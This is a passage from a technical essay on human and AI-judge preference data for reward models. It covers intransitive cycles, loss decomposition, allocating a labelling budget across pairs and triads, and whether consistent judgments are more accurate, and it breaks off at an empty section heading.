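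A separate test gives better evidence that the automatic stage removes errors. People agreed with 86% of a sample of the labels it kept and 92% of the labels it reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering together, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones.

### The loss that no single score can remove

Curation removes contradictions before training. Dong and colleagues studied what they cost a reward model if they stay in the data. For a pair of responses, write p for the share of annotators who prefer the first and q for the reward model's prediction. Write m for the average of p over all the pairs that the model's representation cannot tell apart from this one. Their split of the avoidable loss is then

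avoidable loss = average divergence of m from p + average divergence of q from m.

The first term measures the information that the representation discards. The second measures the disagreement that no single score can fit, provided the scores are the best possible. The split is exact because the model must make the same prediction for all pairs it cannot distinguish, and m is the average of p over those pairs.

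Their example uses the same cycle as the three annotators, with a two-thirds majority on each pair. Suppose each response has two features, and a representation that includes only the first cannot distinguish A from C. B beats one of these two responses two times in three and loses to the other two times in three, so under this representation every average m is one half. Equal scores fit those averages perfectly, and all the loss comes from missing information. A representation with both features distinguishes all three responses, but then no scores can fit the cycle.

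| Representation | Discarded information | Disagreement no score can fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 nats | 0 | 0.057 nats |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 nats | 0.057 nats |

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the second term. For scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the averages m, it is at least the average over triads of

k × (cycle sum)² / 18,

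where the cycle sum uses the log-odds of m, and k is m(1 − m) for the most lopsided pair in the triad. The reason is that any set of scores misses the three log-odds in a triad by a third of the cycle sum on average.

For the three annotators, k is 2/9 and the cycle sum is 2.08. Over comparisons between different responses, the bound is 0.053 nats, close to the actual 0.057. If the odds around the cycle were 9 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the squared cycle sum would be ten times as large, but k would fall to 0.09, so the bound would be only four times as large.

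This result links the decision analysts' measures directly to reward modelling. The geometric consistency index is a third of the average squared cycle sum, so for one triad the bound equals k times the index, divided by 6. A larger network can learn to distinguish more responses, but it cannot reduce this loss as long as it gives each response a single score. The loss may still do little harm if the scores put the responses in a useful order.

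### Whether a richer representation makes the fit worse

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic preferences with a built-in cyclic component, joke ratings from the Jester dataset, rankings of sushi types, and human judgments of chatbot responses from MT-Bench. For the real data, they used a sentence encoder to turn each item into an embedding. They varied the embedding's length and fitted one score to each group of items that were indistinguishable under it. As the embedding grew, the loss from discarded information fell and the loss from disagreement rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate length, although they say only that this may be the case for MT-Bench.

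The theory doesn't explain why the total should rise again. It assumes that a longer embedding keeps every distinction made by a shorter one, so a model with the longer embedding could still assign the same scores. The lowest achievable loss therefore cannot rise, though it can fall or stay level, as in the example with two features. Overfitting to a sample doesn't explain the rise in the real data either, because the researchers measured the loss on the same full datasets they used for fitting. A rise in the total must come from how they obtained the scores, for example an optimisation that stopped too early. In the DPO tests, they fitted no new scores and instead averaged a fixed language model's implicit rewards within each group.

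With limited data, a richer representation could still do worse on new comparisons by learning accidental cycles. That would be a practical reason to prefer a smaller model, but these experiments didn't test it.

The paper also considers repeated training, in which each round makes high-scoring responses more common and then fits the reward model again. Neither kind of loss is guaranteed to fall, and in a synthetic test their total rose over ten rounds. The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same score, because otherwise their frequencies would keep changing. Ordinary RLHF with a fixed reference model has a stable solution, so this result applies only to methods that start each round from the last round's language model.

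It is unknown how much of this carries over to large reward models. The two encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, have about 23 million and 110 million parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion for reward models and reports that larger ones generally generalise better. A large reward model probably distinguishes almost all responses already, so making it larger may have little effect on the tradeoff. It can still improve predictions about responses that annotators never compared, but the paper's tests do not cover those predictions.

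The Skywork models, up to 8 billion parameters, show no sign that an intermediate size performs best. The last column of the table shows their accuracy on 16,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots.

| Base network | Average over seven benchmarks | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6% |
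| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 72.3 | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.1 | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3% |

These figures are consistent with the lower bound, because accuracy can rise with model size while a fixed amount of loss from cycles remains. Curation had also already removed many of the contradictions from the training data.

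To find out how much of a large reward model's loss comes from cycles, researchers would need many votes on every pair in a large number of triads. They could then fit a separate score to each response. The avoidable loss that remained would be the part that no reward model can remove if it gives each response a single score. If the large model's avoidable loss on the same votes were much higher, a better model or more data could still help. If it were about the same, further improvement would require a model that can represent cycles or distinguish between annotators.

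## Whether there are enough comparisons per prompt

Most human preference datasets could not supply those triads. They typically contain one pair of responses per prompt, so there is no missing comparison to infer and no consistency index to calculate. Inferring a missing comparison requires at least three responses to the same prompt and two comparisons that share a response. Checking consistency requires a third comparison, between the two responses not yet compared with each other.

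### Counting the checks

In a comparison graph, n − 1 comparisons are enough to connect n responses. Every comparison after that closes a new loop. A connected graph with m comparisons therefore has

m − n + 1

independent cycles, where a cycle means any closed loop of comparisons, whichever responses won. This is the number of separate ways in which the answers could fail to fit a single set of scores. One pair has 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Three fully compared responses have one, four have three and ten have 36. Four responses form four triads, but the cycle sums of any three of them determine the fourth.

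Comparisons on different prompts don't connect, so a developer has to count the independent cycles for each prompt separately and add up the results. A dataset with a million prompts and one pair for each has no independent cycles. Extra votes on the same pair don't add any. They show whether annotators agree, but Bradley–Terry can reproduce any split between two responses by adjusting the gap between their scores.

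A positive count doesn't guarantee that the comparisons test an annotator's consistency. Sorting responses into a ranked list, as LiRE does with robot recordings, can close loops, but it never includes a comparison whose answer could contradict the earlier ones. Even an annotator who answered at random would produce a list with no contradictions.

### What the human datasets contain

The table shows what people judged in some widely used preference datasets, and in the deliberation data that Nasipuri and colleagues used.

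| Dataset | Responses judged together | Pairs obtained | People per judgment | Can a cycle appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| MultiPref | 2 | 1 | 4 | Not within a pair |
| HelpSteer2 | 1, scored separately | 1 per two responses | 3–5 | No, scores fix the order |
| SHP-2 | Comments in a discussion | Several | The site's voters | No, scores fix the order |
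| InstructGPT rankings | 4–9 | 6–36 | Usually 1 | No, the ranking fixes the order |
| Deliberation statements | 4 | 6 | 5 | Only after pooling |

The largest collections also have this problem. The dataset that Jahan and colleagues assembled has more than four pairs per question, but most of those pairs come from SHP-2, where a cycle is impossible.

When an annotator ranks nine responses, a program derives 36 pairs from that one list, so the cycle rate is zero whether or not the annotator read the responses. The 28 independent cycles among those pairs therefore provide no check on the annotator's consistency. Rankings can reveal inconsistency only between people, as when the majority preferences of five annotators form a cycle.

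MultiPref instead uses its extra labels to repeat judgments on the same pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each pair has two annotations from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers, out of a pool of 227 annotators. To imitate typical RLHF data, *ResponseRank* trained on one of the four annotations, chosen at random, so it treated one vote per pair as the normal case.

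### Spending 12,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 human comparisons. Liu and colleagues, who curated the Skywork data, estimate a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so the labels would cost between $1,200 and $8,400. At their team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, the work would take four to six weeks. The developer could divide the labels in several ways:

| Design | Prompts | Responses | Independent cycles | Triads |
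|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one annotator | 12,000 | 24,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One pair, three annotators | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Three responses, all pairs | 4,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Four responses in a loop | 3,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Four responses, all pairs | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

When annotators compare all pairs of n responses to a prompt, (n − 2)/n of the labels serve as checks. That is a third with three responses, half with four and 80% with ten. These checks still carry information about the scores, but collecting them means the same number of labels covers fewer prompts.

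How much this costs depends on how far labels on the same prompt repeat each other. Leslie Kish, a statistician, described a correction for clustered samples in 1965. By this formula, k labels with a correlation of ρ between them are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent labels. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the 12,000 labels would be worth about 8,600 if the developer bought three per prompt, and 6,000 if the developer bought six. With no correlation, nothing would be lost.

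Counting labels also overstates the price of a triad. An annotator who compares three responses with one another reads one prompt and three responses, while three separate pairs require reading three prompts and six responses. If reading takes most of the time, the same money might buy nearly 8,000 triads instead of 4,000. Skywork's annotators took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, so a developer should budget in hours as well as labels. However, someone who has just chosen A over B and B over C may choose A over C just to be consistent, which makes the third answer a weak test of whether their preferences really are consistent.

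A developer who only wants to know how inconsistent the annotators are doesn't need to spend the whole budget on triads. If the cycle rate is near 16%, about 575 triads are enough to estimate it to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Those triads use 1,725 labels, which leaves 10,275 for single pairs, so the dataset still covers 10,850 prompts, about 90% of the maximum. This seems a better default than using triads for every prompt, since one cycle in a triad doesn't show which of its three labels is wrong.

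### More prompts, more responses or more votes

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) comes closest to testing the budget question, using mathematics problems. It trained reward models on 11,000 questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each, then on smaller sets of questions with 40 solutions each. All the questions with 5 solutions each and an eighth of them with 40 each both give 55,000 solutions. At equal size, the datasets with more questions consistently did better, and their advantage was larger when the reward model had to choose the best of 64 solutions than the best of 4. But the labels recorded whether each solution was correct, so they could not reflect differences in taste or contain cyclic preferences.

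*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, tested whether adding more pairs from the same responses improves performance. It used the UltraFeedback dataset, which has four responses, and so six possible pairs, for each of its 64,000 prompts. The training sets had 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, and the largest included nearly every possible pair. With DPO, the model trained on the largest set performed about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest, and slightly worse on three benchmarks. Adding new prompts did improve performance.

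This is weaker evidence against human triads than it seems. The extra pairs came from a judge model's ratings, so they were necessarily transitive and required no new judgments. The result mostly confirms that rearranging existing ratings into more pairs adds little. Annotators who answered all six questions separately would supply information that the ratings don't contain.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on a very small scale. Its models wrote sonnets, which were scored by how closely their characters matched a reference text. DPO raised the score by 0.28 points, to 41.74, with one pair for each of 65 prompts, but gave no improvement with 325 pairs from 65 prompts. A difference that small could easily be noise. Search research offers a closer parallel to a labelling budget. In *Training Dense Retrievers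 with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a fixed number of relevance labels improved the top of the rankings more when the labels covered more queries.

Repeated votes on the same pair face a similar objection. If annotators err 20% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. Suppose the developer wants to detect a weak effect, such as a slight preference for answers that cite a source. The strength of the evidence grows with

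(number of pairs) × (1 − 2e)²,

where e is the error rate of the final label. That gives 4,320 for 12,000 single votes and about 2,510 for 4,000 majorities, so single votes carry 1.7 times as much evidence. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt, that large enough budgets can favour labelling new items over relabelling old ones under certain assumptions about binary comparisons. The calculation assumes that every disagreement is an error. A developer who wants to know how people's tastes differ has to ask several people about the same pair.

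Data for testing a reward model may need a different design. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality lost when a language model optimises against it. With two responses per prompt, the rank correlation was 0.635 when the language model kept the best of several responses and 0.642 when it was trained with PPO. With five responses, the correlations rose to 0.656 and 0.671, but the researchers had not held the cost constant. In a simulation that held it constant, extra responses still helped in the best-of-several setting, though the benefit soon shrank. They gave no significant advantage with PPO. The simulated annotator sorted the responses, so these data could not contain cycles either.

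These results favour using new prompts for training, but none of the experiments gave people the choice between a fully compared triad and three separate pairs. They therefore can't show whether detecting and repairing cycles in human comparisons would make up for having fewer prompts.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

When a panel can't compare every pair, decision analysts choose the comparisons that bring the weights as close as possible to those from a complete matrix. The table applies this approach to four responses, assuming independent errors of equal size on the log-odds. The last column gives the variance of the estimated log-odds, averaged over all six pairs, as a multiple of the variance of one comparison.

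| Comparisons made | Number | Independent cycles | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Star (one response against each of the others) | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Triangle plus one response attached to it | 4 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Loop of four | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| All but one pair | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| All pairs | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

The star is better than the chain because no two of its responses are more than two steps apart. With a fourth comparison, the loop is better than the triangle because every response appears equally often. The triangle's one advantage, for yes-or-no labels, is that a program can check it for a cyclic triad.

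The best order of questions is harder to find than the best set. Adding one comparison to a star cannot produce the loop, because one response in the star already has three comparisons and each response in the loop has only two. An analyst must therefore accept a slightly worse design after either three or four answers. Csató and Bozóki describe simulations, for up to six options, to find sequences that pass through as many of the best designs as possible. An experiment with people supported the simulated results. These sequences are useful for online questionnaires, where people may leave at any point. Analysts also balance how often each option appears and how often it comes first in a pair.

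Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, bring this kind of design to language models. Generating responses is cheap and labelling them is expensive, so they propose generating many per prompt and asking people about only the most informative pairs. They prove that the quality lost after DPO training depends on the choice of pairs through a single number. When each response to a prompt has its own separate score, this number is proportional to the sum over all pairs of

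π(i) × π(j) × variance(i,j),

where π(i) is the probability that the best language model gives to response i, and variance(i,j) is the variance from the table. Errors between two responses that the model will often produce therefore matter most.

In the paper's simulations, drawing pairs according to the original model's probabilities, which shows annotators mainly the likeliest responses, performed poorly. This leaves the rarer responses with hardly any comparisons, although training may make some of them common. The proposed design reduced the loss by 4% to 44% compared with one earlier method of choosing pairs, and by 58% to 61% compared with another.

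The researchers also trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with only 175 labels. Choosing one pair from eight responses to each prompt gave better results than taking an arbitrary pair, but it still left each prompt with a single comparison and no consistency check. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing the best response in a knockout when human labels are scarce, which also provides no consistency check. The paper gives the number of comparisons for N responses as log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout among eight responses takes seven comparisons, which connect the responses without forming a loop, so the comparisons cannot contradict one another.

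Another strategy is to ask about close pairs, because votes on pairs where one response is clearly better give less information about the gap between the two scores. In simulations, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to label pairs with small predicted gaps and to spend more of the budget in the early rounds of training. The paper notes that it treated every pair as equally costly to label, whereas real annotators may need longer for a close one. Chance cycles are also more common among close responses, so data selected this way will look less consistent than a random sample from the same annotators.

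*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) combines the preference for close pairs with the Swiss system used in chess, where players meet opponents with similar scores. In a simulation with 100 items, comparing all 4,950 pairs gave estimates that correlated at about 0.96 with the true values, and the method reportedly did better with about 550 comparisons. In a second experiment, however, it used nearly 2,500 on average, so the reduction may be closer to half than to nine tenths. Ordinary Bradley–Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it. Few prompts have 100 responses, and the method needs each round's results before it can choose the next pairs, which is awkward for teams that send out annotation in batches.

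Robotics comes closer to these conditions, because a developer can compare all the recordings of one task with each other. Bewley and colleagues used 1,000 simulated preferences among 200 aircraft manoeuvres, which gives 801 independent cycles. Increasing either number brought little improvement, and cutting either to a quarter caused no major drop in performance.

For chatbots, comparing responses to different prompts would also connect the graph. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) found that such comparisons made every method it tested for choosing pairs more efficient. But 12,000 labels can connect at most 12,001 responses, and the design with one pair per prompt has 24,000 responses. Connecting them all would take at least 23,999 labels, and forming a loop as well would take one more.

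### Why judge models change the answer

Having a judge model compare every pair costs much less than paying people to do it. Jahan and colleagues list prices per million tokens of $0.08 for input and $0.30 for output with Llama-4 Scout, and $5 and $15 with GPT-4o. If a comparison takes 1,500 input tokens and 10 output tokens, judging all 45 pairs of ten responses in both orders costs about 1 cent with Llama and 69 cents with GPT-4o. At the Skywork rates, paying people to judge all 45 pairs once would cost between $4.50 and $31.50.

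The complete table gives 36 independent cycles per prompt, so a developer can measure inconsistency, look for the answers that cause it and repair them. Matrix techniques therefore suit AI feedback much better than human feedback. But the cost grows with the square of the number of responses. For a single prompt with 100 responses, the same procedure takes 9,900 judgments and costs about $1.20 with Llama or $76 with GPT-4o. A judge that rates each response separately, as in the *Tulu 3* data, needs only 100 judgments, but its ratings can't reveal a cycle.

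Adding more judge models may help little. By Kish's formula, 32 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones. A table completed by a judge model also records the model's choices, not those of the people it replaces. In tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices matched people's 69% of the time.

### An experiment with a fixed human budget

To find the best use of human labels, researchers could draw prompts from one pool and assign them at random to four designs with 12,000 labels each: single pairs, single pairs with three votes, complete triads, and single pairs with about 575 triads as an audit. The 48,000 labels would cost roughly $4,800 to $33,600 at the Skywork rates. If researchers also recorded the time spent on each answer, they could compare the designs again at equal labelling hours.

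They would then train the same reward model on each set, with several random seeds, and test it on human choices about new prompts. For the triads, they would train one version on the original answers and another on the answers with cycles repaired. Without both versions, a poor result could mean either that repair doesn't help or that its benefit is smaller than the loss from covering fewer prompts.

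The test set would need about 7,800 comparisons to detect a difference of 1 percentage point in accuracy with 80% power, if the two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs. It should include several votes per pair to separate clear preferences from even splits. People should also compare the responses that each reward model ranks highest. If the repaired triads beat the single pairs at equal cost, developers would have a reason to collect complete triads. If they beat only the unrepaired triads, repair would be worthwhile for data that already contain triads, but it would be better to collect new labels on new prompts.

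## Whether consistent judgments are more accurate

A developer who keeps only the more consistent of two annotators can end up with the less accurate one. An annotator who always chooses the longer response never forms a cycle and would repeat every answer in a retest, so any consistency filter would keep all their labels. If the longer response is better on 60% of pairs, those labels are 60% accurate. A careful annotator who judges quality but errs at random on 20% of pairs is 80% accurate, yet forms cycles in 16% of triads.

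Obata and Shiraishi expect reasonably accurate judgments to produce a nearly consistent matrix. That holds when the options have one correct order, because someone who is right about every pair cannot form a cycle. But consistent judgments can still be inaccurate. An annotator who always picks the worse response is also transitive, and the formula for cycles under random error, e(1 − e), gives 16% whether the annotator is wrong on 20% of pairs or on 80%.

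### Conflicts on RewardBench 2

In *Taming the Judge*, an early version of their work on deleting contradictory judgments, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both the consistency and the accuracy of judge models. Each prompt, taken from RewardBench 2, had one preferred response and three rejected ones. The judge compared all six pairs of responses, and the conflict rate was the share of prompts on which its verdicts contained at least one cycle. The rate averaged 4.9% across judge models, with a maximum of 6.7%. A judge that picked the winner of every pair at random would have a conflict on 62.5% of prompts.

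Models with fewer conflicts were not reliably more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest conflict rate but poor accuracy, and Qwen3-32B had the highest rate despite strong accuracy. GPT-5 was the most accurate and had relatively few conflicts.

The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B differently worded instructions and used its verdicts to train a language model. The last column gives the trained model's Arena-Hard score when the reward was the plain win rate, with cycles left in.

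| Instructions | Advice on ties | Conflict rate | Accuracy | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long list of weighted criteria | Avoid them | 6.7% | 85.7% | 51.0 |
| A few lines | Avoid them | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 |
| Safety first, then helpfulness | Mostly avoid them | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.0 |
| The same criteria | Declare one if in any doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.4 |

More accurate instructions produced more conflicts, with a correlation of 0.98. Liu and colleagues call this a fundamental dilemma between accuracy and consistency, but four data points are weak evidence for a general law. The correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to nearly 1, and three of the four conflict rates are within a point of each other.

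Ties probably explain much of the pattern. The last two sets of instructions differ almost only in their advice on ties. A tie adds no arrow to the graph, so it can remove a conflict but never create one. It also counts as a wrong answer, since the judge gets credit only for picking the preferred response. Advice to declare more ties tends to lower both the conflict rate and accuracy, even if the judge's opinion of the responses stays the same.

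Ties scattered at random would not explain a conflict rate as low as 2.3%. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 76.8%, which would happen if about 6% of verdicts turned into ties. That many random ties would break at most 18% of three-way cycles and leave the conflict rate near 4.7%. But the instructions ask for ties in doubtful cases, and cycles tend to arise among close pairs, so these ties could break more cycles than random ones.

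Accuracy and conflicts also depend on different pairs. Only the three comparisons that include the preferred response count towards accuracy, but a cycle can occur among the three rejected responses, which have no correct order if they are equally bad. A judge that always recognised the preferred response and chose at random between the others would be 100% accurate, with a conflict rate of 25%. If a judge always ranked the preferred response last and the others in a fixed order, it would have no conflicts and an accuracy of zero.

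The training results also don't show whether consistency or accuracy matters more. The least accurate instructions produced the highest Arena-Hard score, and Liu and colleagues conclude that consistency is more important than accuracy measured on a benchmark. But the four scores span only 1.4 points, and each is the best score from any training step in two runs. In the later version of the paper, five runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about one point.

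### Averaging a judge model's probabilities

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that reducing inconsistency can improve accuracy. A judge model assigns a probability to each possible verdict, but most developers keep only the most likely one. To limit position bias, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and combined the results in two ways. In one, they took the most likely verdict from each order and recorded a tie if the two disagreed. In the other, they averaged the probabilities before picking a winner.

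Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The most likely verdict is A in the first order and B in the second, so the first method results in a tie. The second method averages the two probabilities for A, which gives 65%, so A wins.

The table compares the methods on MT-Bench. Accuracy is agreement with people on the 1,132 unanimous pairs, with half a point for a tie.

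| Judge model | Intransitive triads, likeliest verdict | Intransitive triads, averaged | Accuracy, likeliest verdict | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explains first | 2.6% | 0.7% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 2.2% | 0.3% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explains first | 23.4% | 4.0% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict only | 21.8% | 2.3% | 63.0% | 76.5% |

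Averaging reduced intransitivity and raised accuracy in every row, although GPT-4o's gains amount to only about 3 to 11 pairs. Ties again account for much of the improvement. When both orders favour the same response, the two methods give the same answer, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from pairs that the first method calls ties. Llama's 13.5-point gain requires at least 27% of pairs to have been ties. Wang and colleagues also count a triad as intransitive if A beats B and B ties with C, but A doesn't beat C. Ties therefore raise their measure of inconsistency but lower the one used in the RewardBench 2 test, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

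Reading down the table, however, shows that asking for a verdict without an explanation made judgments more consistent but less accurate. Intransitivity and accuracy both fell for both judges under both methods. Another change in the same experiment improved both consistency and accuracy.

A judge model that gives each response a single score cannot produce a cycle of preferences. On MT-Bench, four such judges ranged in accuracy from 59.5% to 83.6%, depending on the model, the prompt and the method of reading the model's probabilities. All four were less accurate than GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons.

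### How bias and random error combine

These results fit together if we separate two kinds of error. Suppose a judge has a private ranking that agrees with the correct one on a share b of pairs, and departs from it at random with probability e. The judge is right after following a correct private preference or departing from an incorrect one, so

accuracy = b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e.

The cycle rate depends only on e.

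| Agreement of private ranking with the truth (b) | Accuracy, e = 20% | Accuracy, e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 60% | 56% | 59% |
| 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Cycle rate in every row | 16% | 4.75% |

The same reduction in random error raises accuracy by 15 percentage points for a judge whose own ranking is correct, but by only 3 points for a judge whose ranking is right on 60% of pairs. If a judge's ranking is wrong on more than half of pairs, greater consistency makes the judge less accurate.

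Averaging probabilities probably reduces e and leaves b much the same, so consistency and accuracy both improve. Choosing a different judge model, or asking it not to explain its verdict, can change b as well, and then the cycle rate is a poor guide to accuracy. The formula may also explain why ELSPR's filtering reduced intransitivity much more than it improved agreement with people, because filtering can remove random contradictions from the labels but leave a shared bias.

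Filtering has limited benefit even when all errors are random. If a developer dropped every cyclic triad from the careful annotator's labels, 16% of the triads would be lost and the accuracy of the remaining labels would rise only from 80% to about 84%. The same filter would remove nothing from the labels of the annotator who always chose the longer response.

### Questions with known answers

Decision analysts can test a judge's accuracy on questions of physical fact. A classic AHP exercise asks people to compare the areas of five geometric figures in pairs. One set of answers was both consistent and accurate, with a consistency ratio of 0.003 and errors in the five estimated shares that added up to only 0.040. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. If a judge raised every true ratio to the power of 0.7, a figure 9.4 times as large as another would be judged 4.8 times as large. For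 any three figures A, B and C, the judged ratio of A to B times that of B to C would still equal that of A to C, so the consistency ratio would be zero, but the total error would be 0.172.

Simulations cannot show how common such biases are. *The quality of priority ratios estimation* (Kazibudzki, 2017) uses simulations to look for consistency measures that are associated with more accurate weights. A simulation that adds independent random errors to true weights builds in a link between consistency and accuracy, and leaves out the errors that would break that link.

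Even with random errors, the link is weaker than it looks. Let x, y and z be the errors in a judge's log-ratios for A over B, B over C and A over C. The cycle sum is x + y − z. Logarithmic least squares removes a third of it from the first answer, so the error in the fitted log-ratio of A to B is

x − (x + y − z)/3 = (2x − y + z)/3.

If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, this quantity is statistically independent of the cycle sum. The same is true of the other two fitted ratios and of larger matrices. So if a judge's reliability is constant, a consistent matrix gives no more accurate weights than an inconsistent one. A low index is evidence of accurate weights only because it suggests that the judge makes smaller errors in general, and a single triad is weak evidence of that.

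Automatically correcting inconsistent judgments does not necessarily make them more accurate. Software could replace every answer with the ratio of the fitted weights, which would reduce the consistency ratio to zero without changing any weight. Corrections that do change the weights can make them less accurate, as happened in Saaty and Tran's drinks exercise.

People don't necessarily prefer corrected results either. In *Are inconsistent decisions better*, Linares (2009) had graduate students compare cars, then used an algorithm to remove the intransitivities from their answers. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, by Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, reports that most of the 18 students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. The sample is small, but if 70% of such students would find the corrected ranking better, a majority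 of 18 would say otherwise only about 2% of the time. A modest benefit remains possible, and a student's preference between cars can only be checked against the student's own opinion.

Asking people to revise their own judgments may work better than letting an algorithm decide. Cavallo and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Alessio Ishizaka and others asked people to rank options at the start, after making the comparisons, and after seeing the AHP result. The rankings were similar, but people used the AHP result to adjust theirs. This supports involving people in the revision, although they may adopt a suggested ranking because a respectable method produced it.

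The form of the question affects consistency too. In Cavallo and colleagues' experiment, 120 students compared universities, 30 using each of four answer formats. Those who expressed preferences as differences were the least consistent, behind those who used ratios or degrees between 0 and 1. But differences have no natural unit, so a student who answers in tens instead of ones gets ten times the inconsistency score for the same opinion. Part of the result may therefore reflect the size of the numbers students chose. Comparing annotators on a consistency index is risky if they use different scales, or use the same scale differently.

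Forecasting researchers have a similar debate about coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance is incoherent. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, report recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes earlier findings that adjusting probabilities to make them coherent and giving coherent judges more weight improve accuracy. These methods are appealing because they don't require knowing the right answers in advance.

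*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) describes influential theories in which accurate judgments need not be coherent, and notes empirical support for them. These theories and the view that coherent judgments are more accurate can both be right about different groups of people. If forecasters differ mainly in care and numeracy, coherence will identify the better ones. But a forecaster who knows nothing can be perfectly coherent by assigning 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite.

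### Training people to follow a rule

A developer can also try to make annotators answer in the way the reward model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People learned these rewards, then compared short paths. The learning algorithm received only their choices, so the researchers could check the rewards it inferred against the true ones.

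The researchers trained people to follow one of two rules. "Partial return" means choosing the path whose own rewards add up to more, and "regret" means choosing the path that departs less from the best possible play. Suppose two paths have five moves each. One collects two coins while heading away from the goal, for a total of −3, and the other heads straight for the goal, for a total of −5. Partial return favours the first path and regret favours the second. Both rules give transitive answers when applied without error.

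After training, each person compared 50 pairs of paths, either in the same game or in a new one with different rewards. In a separate test, the researchers changed only the question, replacing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each condition had nine or ten people. The table compares these groups with people who had no such training or saw the neutral question.

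| Intervention | Rule | Choices closer to the rule? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Question wording | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Question wording | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

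The researchers judged a set of learned rewards by how often the resulting driver reached at least 90% of the best possible improvement over random play. The interventions helped in most conditions. However, people trained on partial return in the original game followed the rule more closely, yet the algorithm learned worse rewards from their choices. This result is an exception to the researchers' conclusion that all the training led to better rewards.

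Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the exception to information that choices based on partial return cannot reveal. For example, if two paths have the same number of moves and neither reaches the goal, adding 2 points to the reward for every move doesn't change which path has the higher total. But it changes the best way to play, because a vehicle that gains a point per move can keep raising its total by driving forever. So even answers that follow the rule perfectly can leave the algorithm unable to tell these rewards apart.

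In the new game, the mismatch was reversed after regret training: the learned rewards were better, but how well people followed the rule didn't detectably change. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. With so few people per condition, the better rewards could also reflect who happened to be in each group. The researchers repeatedly divided each group's choices into different training sets, which doesn't show how much the results would vary with new people.

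Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, based on a path's expected outcome, but the only statistically significant shift was towards regret.

The method depends on choosing a rule that serves the purpose. Training annotators to prefer the longer response would make their choices predictable but no more accurate. In the game, the researchers could check a rule against known rewards, but chatbot developers have no known rewards for questions of taste. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between their rules largely disappear when people judge single responses, so the results apply more directly to agents that take many steps.

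### A test with every pair labelled

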